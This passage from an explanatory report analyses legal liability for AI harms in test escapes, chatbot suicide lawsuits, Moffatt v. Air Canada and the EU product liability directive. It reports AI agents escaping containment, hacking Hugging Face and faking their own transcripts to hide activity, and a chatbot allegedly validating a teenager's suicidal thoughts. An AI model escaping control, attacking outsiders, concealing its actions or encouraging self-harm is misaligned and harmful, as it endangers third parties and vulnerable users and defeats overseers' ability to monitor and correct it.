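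OpenAI can argue that its models escaped through a software flaw that nobody knew about, but a developer can still be careless without foreseeing the particular flaw if it should have expected an escape attempt and watched for one. How OpenAI found out therefore matters. OpenAI wrote in its disclosure that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks and, by its own account, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

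Victims of Anthropic's incidents could use the company's own report as evidence, because it lists real-time monitoring and checks of internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. All three testers have a partial defence that they followed industry custom, since AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in such tests. That defence weakens with each disclosure. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, expects that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent but that later defendants could not.

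A careless tester might still avoid paying damages. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, which includes the wages and consultants' fees spent on a clean-up. A victim would have a stronger claim if it could show damage to its data or equipment.

Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether the companies took reasonable care. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) supports it for advanced AI in general. Courts normally reserve strict liability for activities that are highly dangerous even when done carefully. OpenAI's incident fits that description better than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw, while an ordinary network check might have prevented Anthropic's incident. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Calo doubts that courts will impose strict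 liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful.

Product liability fits worst. It generally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI described the more capable of its two models as an internal research prototype it never meant to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on general release on 9 July, but OpenAI was testing it without the classifiers that customers' versions had, so a flaw in the tested version isn't necessarily a flaw in the product. The victims' complaint is also about OpenAI's conduct in running a test.

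Computer-misuse law describes the harm best, but the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Gabriel Weil, another law professor quoted by eNCA, points out that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had done the same thing. Calo thinks a criminal case would probably fail because prosecutors would have to prove at least recklessness. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the argument for applying the Act plausible enough for prosecutors to test. It also wants Congress to extend the Act to developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents.

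The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes such access. LASST also relies on a 2026 California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and it alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It may also have to show that it is entitled to sue over an intrusion into another organisation's computers.

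The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes avoiding this problem by having courts treat an AI's actions as the company's own and, where the law requires intent, ask whether the AI had it. This would help Hugging Face, but a model's intent is even harder to prove than that of employees. AISI had full access to its own tests and still could not establish when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

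### Dividing responsibility

OpenAI ran its own test, chose the safeguards and built the environment, so it is the obvious defendant for the harm to Hugging Face.

Responsibility for Anthropic's incidents is more evenly divided. Irregular supplied the test environment and, in one case, gave a fictional target a name that matched a real company's website. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could search. Neither company knew that the connection was open, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between them. A company is usually not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but it is liable for its own, and Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible rule for engineers,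 but it does not commit Anthropic to paying all the damages. An indemnity in the contract could determine how the two companies finally divide the damages, though it would not limit the victims' claims.

A benchmark's creator bears much less responsibility. OpenAI's models were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, but ExploitGym's creator did not switch off the models' safeguards or design OpenAI's network. A victim would need evidence that the creator did more than write the tasks, for example that it gave setup instructions it knew to be unsafe.

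The supplier of Artifactory, the outside software with the unknown flaw, is a more plausible defendant for a product claim because customers already used Artifactory, unlike OpenAI's prototype. But a flaw alone does not prove carelessness, and the supplier could argue that it made Artifactory to store software packages, whereas OpenAI relied on it to help confine hacking agents.

In AISI's case, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models, but the institute opened the internet connection and switched off the filters. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with others bearing a share if their choices contribute to the harm. Here AISI made the decisive choices, so it should bear most of the responsibility.

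### Lawsuits and official inquiries

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the company would not take legal action at this time. He asked OpenAI to publish the records of its agents' actions and to commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Others have gone further:

- On 3 August the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop this kind of test until it could show that it could run them safely.
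- On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena under the state's consumer-protection laws.
- In September California opened an investigation, and it had served a subpoena by 2 October. Duball also reported that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.
- On 29 September LASST filed its suit, which asks the court to prevent a repeat. OpenAI called it "completely without merit".
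- On 2 November Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported a subpoena from Delaware, whose Department of Justice had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier.
- On 16 November California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance.

California alleges more than 80 escapes from containment (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*) and accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The state wants an injunction and civil penalties, which would punish OpenAI and might prevent another incident but would not in themselves compensate Hugging Face. Both suits were still at an early stage at the beginning of December, with no public settlement.

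### Did the law require a report?

California officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* how the law's definition of a reportable incident leads to that result. The breach caused neither injury nor enormous damage, so only the category for deception by a model could apply. New York and Illinois use the same wording in their definitions.

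In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. LawAI later noted that some had faked their own transcripts, which makes deception easier to prove. The exception for tests meant to provoke deception arguably does not apply, because OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A breach that caused limited financial damage may not show this. A developer may also need to investigate an incident to determine whether it meets the conditions, though reports are meant to prompt such investigations.

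SB 53's compute threshold leaves another gap, because the public does not know whether the internal model mainly responsible for the breach exceeded it.

The EU rule depends on two words. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report any "serious incident" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines this as an event that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

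- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Harm to property is the only part of the definition that plausibly fits the Hugging Face breach, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition did not require OpenAI to report anything. LawAI says this problem arose because legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use, then applied it to general-purpose models without adapting it.

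The European Commission's guidelines go further and include "serious cybersecurity breaches", giving cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights as examples. The second example suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also requires a report when a model's involvement directly or indirectly leads to such a breach. Neither document binds a court, but this reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since the AI Office can hardly supervise dangerous models without reports of their attacks.

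It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses. GPT-5.6 Sol helps bring the July breach within the Act, because OpenAI released it while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that a report triggered by Sol would have to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the breach.

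OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. AISI's incident fits the rules even less well, because the institute is not a provider and found no resulting harm.

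### Proposals for reporting and investigation

California's September executive order asked officials to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident. LawAI proposes amendments to SB 53 that would:

- require a report whenever a model gets round its developer's controls or carries out an autonomous cyberattack, or someone gains access to unreleased weights, even if nobody suffers harm;
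- cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including internal ones and those still in training, whatever their training compute;
- require developers to report near misses, maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and keep the evidence for five years;
- let the state compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings.

For the EU, LawAI suggests clearer guidelines and coverage of internal models whose use has a substantial effect in the EU.

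Investigation powers are the most valuable part of the American proposal. California currently requires developers to report little more than a date, a reason and a short description, which could not have settled whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed the breach first. Covering internal models is almost as important, because developers often use their most capable models before anyone else can, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

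The first proposal could create a lot of paperwork. If California is right about the 80 escapes, OpenAI alone would have had to file dozens of reports, many perhaps about minor events. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first, then a full report once the company has dealt with the incident or if officials ask for one. That would keep engineers free during an emergency and let the state choose which events to pursue.

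### Would liability discourage testing?

Realistic tests of hacking ability carry some risk to outsiders. If every accident leads to a lawsuit, a company may test less, use easier tests or avoid looking for past accidents. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and a company more worried about lawsuits might not have reviewed them. Irregular argued, in a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, that the incidents demonstrate "the need for rigorous testing".

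The objection has some force against the attorneys general's demand that OpenAI stop this kind of test altogether, because a long halt would mean developers released models without knowing what the models could do. It has much less force against negligence claims, which penalise careless containment but let careful testers continue. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the necessary precautions were available. Without liability, outsiders such as Hugging Face pay part of the cost of tests that benefit the developer, which the economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in the Mondaq commentary, calls "a classic externality".

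Strict liability would deter more testing than negligence liability, because even a careful tester would have to pay for harm. For a large developer, the extra cost may still be modest. If each of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents had lost a hypothetical $1 million, compensation would have come to about $21 for each run reviewed. One accident at a hospital or power company could cost far more, and a small evaluator might be unable to insure against it. Developers could take on that risk by indemnifying the outside evaluators that test their models.

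Lawmakers can also protect reporting without taking away victims' claims. Under the EU Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further with a safe harbour like aviation's, which would shield companies that report incidents from regulators' penalties. If the safe harbour covered only penalties, Hugging Face could still sue for its losses. Arnold and Llerena add that reporting rules need minimum standards for risk assessment. If a company has to report only what its own assessments find, it can reduce its reporting duties by assessing less.

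## Raine v. OpenAI and other suits over harm from released chatbots

The victims of the July 2026 test incidents had never used the models that harmed them, but most private suits over chatbots come from users or their families, who can bring the usual claims against a product's maker. In the best-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Adam, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. No court has yet decided whether his parents' allegations are true.

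### What the Raines allege and must prove

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and later told it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The family's *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed on 22 October 2025, alleges that ChatGPT validated those thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. By March 2025, he was allegedly using it for nearly four hours a day. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but that the company never stopped a conversation.

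*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that suits like this apply familiar legal doctrines to a new kind of harm. The original version of the suit, Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint*, already included the four main claims. For each claim, the Raines must also prove that the defect or carelessness was a substantial factor in Adam's death.

| Claim | What the Raines must prove | What they allege |
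|---|---|---|
| Design defect (strict liability) | GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or the risks of its design outweighed the benefits | Features that encouraged dependence; no automatic end to conversations about self-harm |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | The danger was known or knowable at the time, and OpenAI did not warn of it adequately | No warning about dependence or about safeguards that weaken in long conversations |
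| Negligent design | A reasonably careful company would have designed or tested the product differently | Shortened testing, weakened behaviour rules, no age checks |
| Negligent failure to warn | A reasonably careful company would have given a warning | OpenAI knew of the dangers, while parents had no way to see them |

The other three claims are for unfair competition, the parents' own losses, and the losses Adam could have claimed if he had lived. The Raines want damages and a court order that would impose controls no legislature has required of OpenAI. The order would require the company to verify users' ages, automatically end conversations about self-harm methods, and submit to quarterly independent audits.

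California's rule on design defects is more favourable to the Raines than the general American rule. If they show that ChatGPT's design helped to cause the death, OpenAI has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The Raines don't strictly need to identify a safer design, but they argue that ChatGPT could have refused, as it already did when users asked for copyrighted song lyrics.

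The failure-to-warn claims depend on what a warning would have changed. The Raines allege that a warning would have led them to prevent or monitor Adam's use of ChatGPT. That is plausible if the warning had been a prominent message to parents, but much less so if it had been a sentence in the terms of service.

Both strict liability claims also require ChatGPT to be a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the strict liability claims could fail, but the negligence claims could continue, because service providers also have to take reasonable care. Some new liability statutes specify whether software like ChatGPT is a product.

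### Shortened testing as evidence

The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May, the day before Google was due to present a new Gemini model. Citing press reports, they say OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers look for ways to misuse a system or make it cause harm. The complaint quotes an employee who said the company had planned its launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

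If this is true, it would help show carelessness. But according to GPT-4o's system card, outside testers worked on the model from early March to late June 2024, so the single week cannot have been all the testing. The employees who called the process "squeezed" belonged to the preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. More time testing whether GPT-4o could help someone build a weapon might have revealed nothing about how it would respond to a suicidal teenager. To connect the testing with Adam's death, the Raines have to show that a test OpenAI skipped or cut short would probably have found the fault that harmed him.

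The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, is more useful to the Raines. They infer from it that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o mainly with single prompts. GPT-4o scored 100% on single-prompt tests of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. Adam's conversations were long, so the multi-turn test was much closer to his situation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade".

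The 73.5% score depends on which conversations OpenAI chose for the test, so it does not mean that GPT-4o failed in a quarter of real conversations about self-harm. If OpenAI learned of the weakness only after April 2025, a jury could hardly blame the company for ignoring it. The jury could still find that a careful company would have tested long conversations earlier, because people obviously have them.

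Both sides also need to know which version of GPT-4o Adam used. OpenAI updated the weights several times during the model's first year, and Adam's conversations lasted about seven months, so he may have used more than one. The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 cannot have contributed to his death, because it came out two weeks afterward. A model tested in August 2025 may not have behaved like the one he used in March. If OpenAI has kept the old weights, prompts and filters, the family's experts can ask for them in discovery, the stage before trial when each side has to hand over evidence. Without them, the experts would have to rely on the conversations and OpenAI's records.

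### Altered behaviour rules as evidence

The amended complaint adds a history of OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT:

- Guidelines from July 2022 required a refusal when a user asked for inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm.
- On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec. ChatGPT was now to let users with mental health problems feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources where applicable. It "should not change or quit the conversation".
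- On 12 February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. ChatGPT still had to avoid encouraging or enabling self-harm.

The Raines allege that OpenAI made these changes deliberately, to keep people using ChatGPT. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the family's lawyers said the amendment changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. The family also has more to prove under the new theory, and California allows punitive damages only if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

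Dated rules are good evidence of what a company decided and when, but the two sides read these rules differently. The Raines say the 2022 guidelines banned any discussion of suicide. The passage they quote covers requests for harmful content, so OpenAI could argue that it never required ChatGPT to turn away someone in distress. There is also a reasonable case for not ending such a conversation abruptly. Clinicians cited in the complaint recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and directing the person to someone they trust or a crisis line. This differs from both a bare refusal and an instruction never to quit the conversation.

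The timing suggests that the February revision led Adam to chat more, but it is weak evidence of causation. He allegedly went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 in April. However, his messages flagged for self-harm had been rising since December, from two or three a week to more than 20. His worsening condition could explain some or all of the heavier use.

Publishing a rule also does not by itself change a model, as the sycophantic update of April 2025 showed. The Raines therefore need internal records that link the February revision to a change in the system Adam used. They make some of their allegations "on information and belief", meaning they expect to find the proof in discovery. One of these is that OpenAI's own data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises. A change record with test results from before and after each revision could help whichever side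 is right.

Improvements made after a death can be used as evidence. OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raines sued. California normally bars plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to repair their products. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court allowed such evidence in a strict liability case. The Raines claim both negligence and strict liability, so a jury might be allowed to consider the controls only for the strict liability claim.

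### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. Its main defence is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, which the company argued is clear from a full reading of the chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that Adam had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he started using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

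An earlier risk of suicide does not rule out liability, because ChatGPT need only have been a substantial factor in the death, not the sole cause. But it makes the case harder to prove, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide. The 100 referrals support OpenAI's claim that its safeguards worked at least some of the time, but they are also compatible with the Raines' account, in which ChatGPT mentioned help and then continued a harmful conversation.

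In a passage quoted by Futurism, OpenAI also attributes the harm, "in whole or in part", to Adam's misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. His use is difficult to call unforeseeable, because OpenAI's own rules include instructions for conversations with suicidal users, so the company must have expected to have such users. The words "in part" could still matter, because under California's comparative negligence rule any fault assigned to Adam would reduce the damages.

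OpenAI also cited its terms of service in its defence, including restrictions on use by under-18s and on content about suicide and self-harm, and a clause under which people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. Such terms can show that OpenAI gave some warning, but they offer weaker protection against liability, because minors can usually cancel their contracts and companies generally cannot use small print to escape strict liability for physical injury. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" in a statement quoted by PC Gamer.

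OpenAI says that the Raines quoted selectively from the chats. It gave the full transcripts to the court under seal, so the public cannot check either side's description of them and should treat both with caution. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that these cases involve private information that needs to be handled with sensitivity, which is a fair reason for sealing the transcripts.

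### Thirty-three coordinated suits

The Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, joined Raine with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused all 12 until a judge could take charge of them. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Their suit was the oldest of the ChatGPT death cases in the group, so they had the most to lose from a delay.

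The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of the suits. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, two of them minors. Soon after the order, OpenAI disclosed that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more cases. By 1 December 2026 there were 33, including one by a Lebanese father over the death of his 15-year-old son, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (late 2026) treats it as an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. At the beginning of December, Raine had no public trial date and there had been no ruling on whether its claims were true.

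Coordination lets one judge decide common questions once, such as whether ChatGPT is a product and which testing records OpenAI must hand over, but each family still has to prove what caused its own loss. The lawyers who requested coordination argued that the cases involve the same product "and even version", though several sets of weights have been called GPT-4o.

Plaintiffs who survived may also have to show physical injury. Mondaq's article on product claims against AI companies describes a New York federal ruling that dismissed claims about addiction to a platform because the state's product liability law requires such injury. The ruling does not bind California's courts, but similar reasoning would hurt the cases of people who allege only delusions or distress.

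Judges have made two other decisions that bear on control or procedure without settling who is liable:

- On 13 April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until 6 May. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that his former girlfriend had sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her. A court can therefore restrict one person's use of a chatbot quickly, before deciding whether the company is at fault.
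- The same month, a federal judge refused to pause or dismiss a suit over a murder-suicide merely because a related case was pending in state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his doubt that the state case would resolve the federal one. Two courts could now reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

Eight state attorneys general also announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

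### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most detailed ruling so far comes from an earlier case. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs an app called Character.AI where users talk to AI characters, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025) reported on 21 May 2025 that Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Florida, had refused the defendants' request to dismiss the case.

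At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow a claim. Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia complained about the app's design and not about the ideas its characters expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes this distinction between design and content. A missing age check or a feature that encourages dependence can be a design defect, but a claim that a character expressed a bleak philosophy is much closer to a complaint about content. Many of the Raines' allegations concern design, but the conversations they quote involve both design and content.

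The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could raise its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech. Most of Garcia's claims went ahead (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Tech Justice Law Project, which represented her, stressed that the founders and Google also had to stay in the case.

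The parties settled in January 2026, before trial, and did not publish the terms. Lawyers disagree about what the case decided because it ended without a final decision. National Law Review says the court treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq considers the question open. Both are right in a sense, because Conway accepted the product argument only to let the case continue. Her ruling may persuade the California judge but does not bind the state's courts.

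Neither Conway's ruling in Garcia nor the California coordination order settles how Section 230 applies to chatbots. This 1996 federal law generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, such as a user's post on a social network. Plaintiffs argue that it does not cover a chatbot's human-like design, persistent memory or features meant to keep people engaged. They can add that the company's own model wrote the answers. A defendant can reply that the model works from users' prompts and from text written by other people. The argument for immunity seems weaker for a chatbot than for a social network.

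### When the defendant is bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* mentions several suits by families whose children had died or harmed themselves.

A company's bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private suits against it. Families with unresolved claims have to file them with the bankruptcy court by a deadline. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are usually paid first, and the families share whatever is left with other unsecured creditors. A family that settled earlier but has not received all the money becomes a creditor too.

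In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. If, for illustration, $20 million of this remained for unsecured creditors with claims totaling $100 million, each would receive 20 cents on the dollar, and a family with a $5 million claim would get $1 million. Bankruptcy courts often let buyers take a business free of its old debts, in which case the family could not recover the other $4 million from the new owner.

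Insurance might cover part of the shortfall. Families can also pursue other defendants, since one company's bankruptcy does not normally stop suits against its founders or business partners. Conway's decision to keep Google in the Garcia case matters to other claimants because it suggests that a solvent company may be liable for a chatbot it helped to build, if the plaintiffs can show that its help was substantial and that it knew of the danger.

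According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state attorneys general told the court on 14 October that any sale must address child safety and privacy, and reserved the right to object. These demands could protect future users but would not increase the money available to people already harmed. Claimants also have an interest in what happens to the company's data, because old chats and safety records may be the only evidence of what a child saw.

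### Moffatt v. Air Canada: the deployer pays

The clearest decision for deployers that did not develop their own chatbot comes from a small Canadian case. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly said that customers could apply for the discount after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the case in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal described this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make those answers accurate, and that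 Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. Another page on the site gave the correct rule, but the tribunal did not accept this as a defense because customers had no reason to know which source to trust.

Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. No supplier of the chatbot was a party, so the tribunal did not consider whether one should share the cost. If a supplier was at fault, Air Canada would have had to recover the money under its contract. For Moffatt, claiming against Air Canada alone was much simpler than finding out who had built the software and why it gave the wrong answer. The same approach would help the customer in the pharmacy example, though a claim for a serious injury would need far more evidence of causation than one for a refund.

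### Which faults courts have identified

No court in these cases has found that a fault in training caused an injury. Conway only assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. The Raines' allegations about flattery and altered behaviour rules would concern training if the family proves that OpenAI taught GPT-4o to behave that way.

Moffatt comes closest to a finding about deployment. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for giving customers inaccurate information, but it had no evidence about how the chatbot worked and did not identify the technical cause. The Raines also make several allegations about deployment, including that OpenAI had no effective age check and did not act when its software flagged Adam's messages. These may be easier to prove than a training fault, because a log can show that the software flagged a message and nobody acted on it, while explaining why a model's weights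 produced a particular answer is much harder.

No court in these cases has accepted misuse as a complete defence either. The order against the alleged stalker temporarily limited what that one user could do, but did not decide whether he or OpenAI was legally responsible for the harm.

The C$812 judgment is therefore the only final one among the cases described here. More settlements like Garcia's would compensate families sooner and spare them a trial, but they could keep the testing records out of public view and leave the main legal questions undecided.

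## Liability rules in force and proposed: the EU directive and the American bills

American courts have not finally decided whether a chatbot is a product, but legislators can settle that question by statute. The European Union has done so in Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 product liability directive. California has removed one defence that AI companies might use. Most other American proposals are still bills, and they differ on who should pay, what the victim has to prove and whether companies can shift the cost by contract.

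### What counts as a defective product in the EU

The directive applies to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction made the start date one day earlier. The summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still uses the original wording.

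Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software, including AI systems, is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or the supplier's servers. A company that develops an AI system is a manufacturer. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Information on its own is not a product, which could cause disputes about chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the 1985 directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product just because a column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The developer of a chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose could argue that this is also just bad advice. The victim would have a good reply in the new directive's recitals (the explanatory text before the binding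 articles), under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable use, including predictable misuse by groups such as children. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so terms of service like those OpenAI cites in the *Raine* case would not be enough. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. A recall counts as evidence but creates no presumption of a defect, so a company could withdraw an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, without conceding that it was defective.

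The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It removes the old €500 deductible for property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Only human beings can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work or for data they use for work even in part. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not covered on their own. Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover its clean-up costs, nor could Jake Moffatt have used it to recover his air fare.

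The directive's exclusion of financial loss matters most for agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) observes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's money. JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its agent, and the directive does not change that.

### Updates, missing updates and modifications

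Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The new directive removes this defence if the product is still within the manufacturer's control and the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a developer that hosts its model remains responsible for the model's safety long after release.

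The directive makes manufacturers liable for damage if a missing update leaves the product unsafe, though it does not oblige anyone to supply updates. A manufacturer is not liable if it supplies a fix and the owner fails to install it. This exception suits published weights better than hosted models, because users of a hosted model have nothing to install.

Another company can become the manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original maker's control. If product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

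- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

The modifier is not liable if it proves that the damage came from a part it had not changed. The test for substantial modification depends on function and risk, so it could cover someone who uses little compute to fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, a case that the AI Act's one-third compute threshold misses. The Commission's guidelines describe that threshold as only indicative, so a modifier would not have a very strong argument that it is the relevant product safety rule.

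A manufacturer's own update can also be a substantial modification. The law then treats the product as newly marketed on the day of the change, which starts a new ten-year period for claims. A substantial update can also bring an older product under the new rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that any "substantial modification or update" after the start date may have this effect, but the directive requires the update to be substantial.

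Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, a month before the start date, so an injury caused by that version might fall under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. This is uncertain because EU product law usually dates each individual item, not the product line, and it is unclear how that applies to a hosted model that new customers join every day. Removing Fable's biology classifiers would probably be a substantial change, while limiting the length of answers would not. One possible loophole is that a developer that listed every conceivable change in its first risk assessment could argue that no later change was unforeseen.

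### Evidence, presumptions and defences

A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can require the defendant to compile new documents from existing records and present them in an understandable form. A victim might obtain a developer's test results this way, including the Model Report that the AI Office keeps confidential. Reed Smith warns companies that messages with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries, so a developer might also have to disclose a memo discussing whether to release a risky update.

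The court must presume that the product was defective if

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose;
- the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
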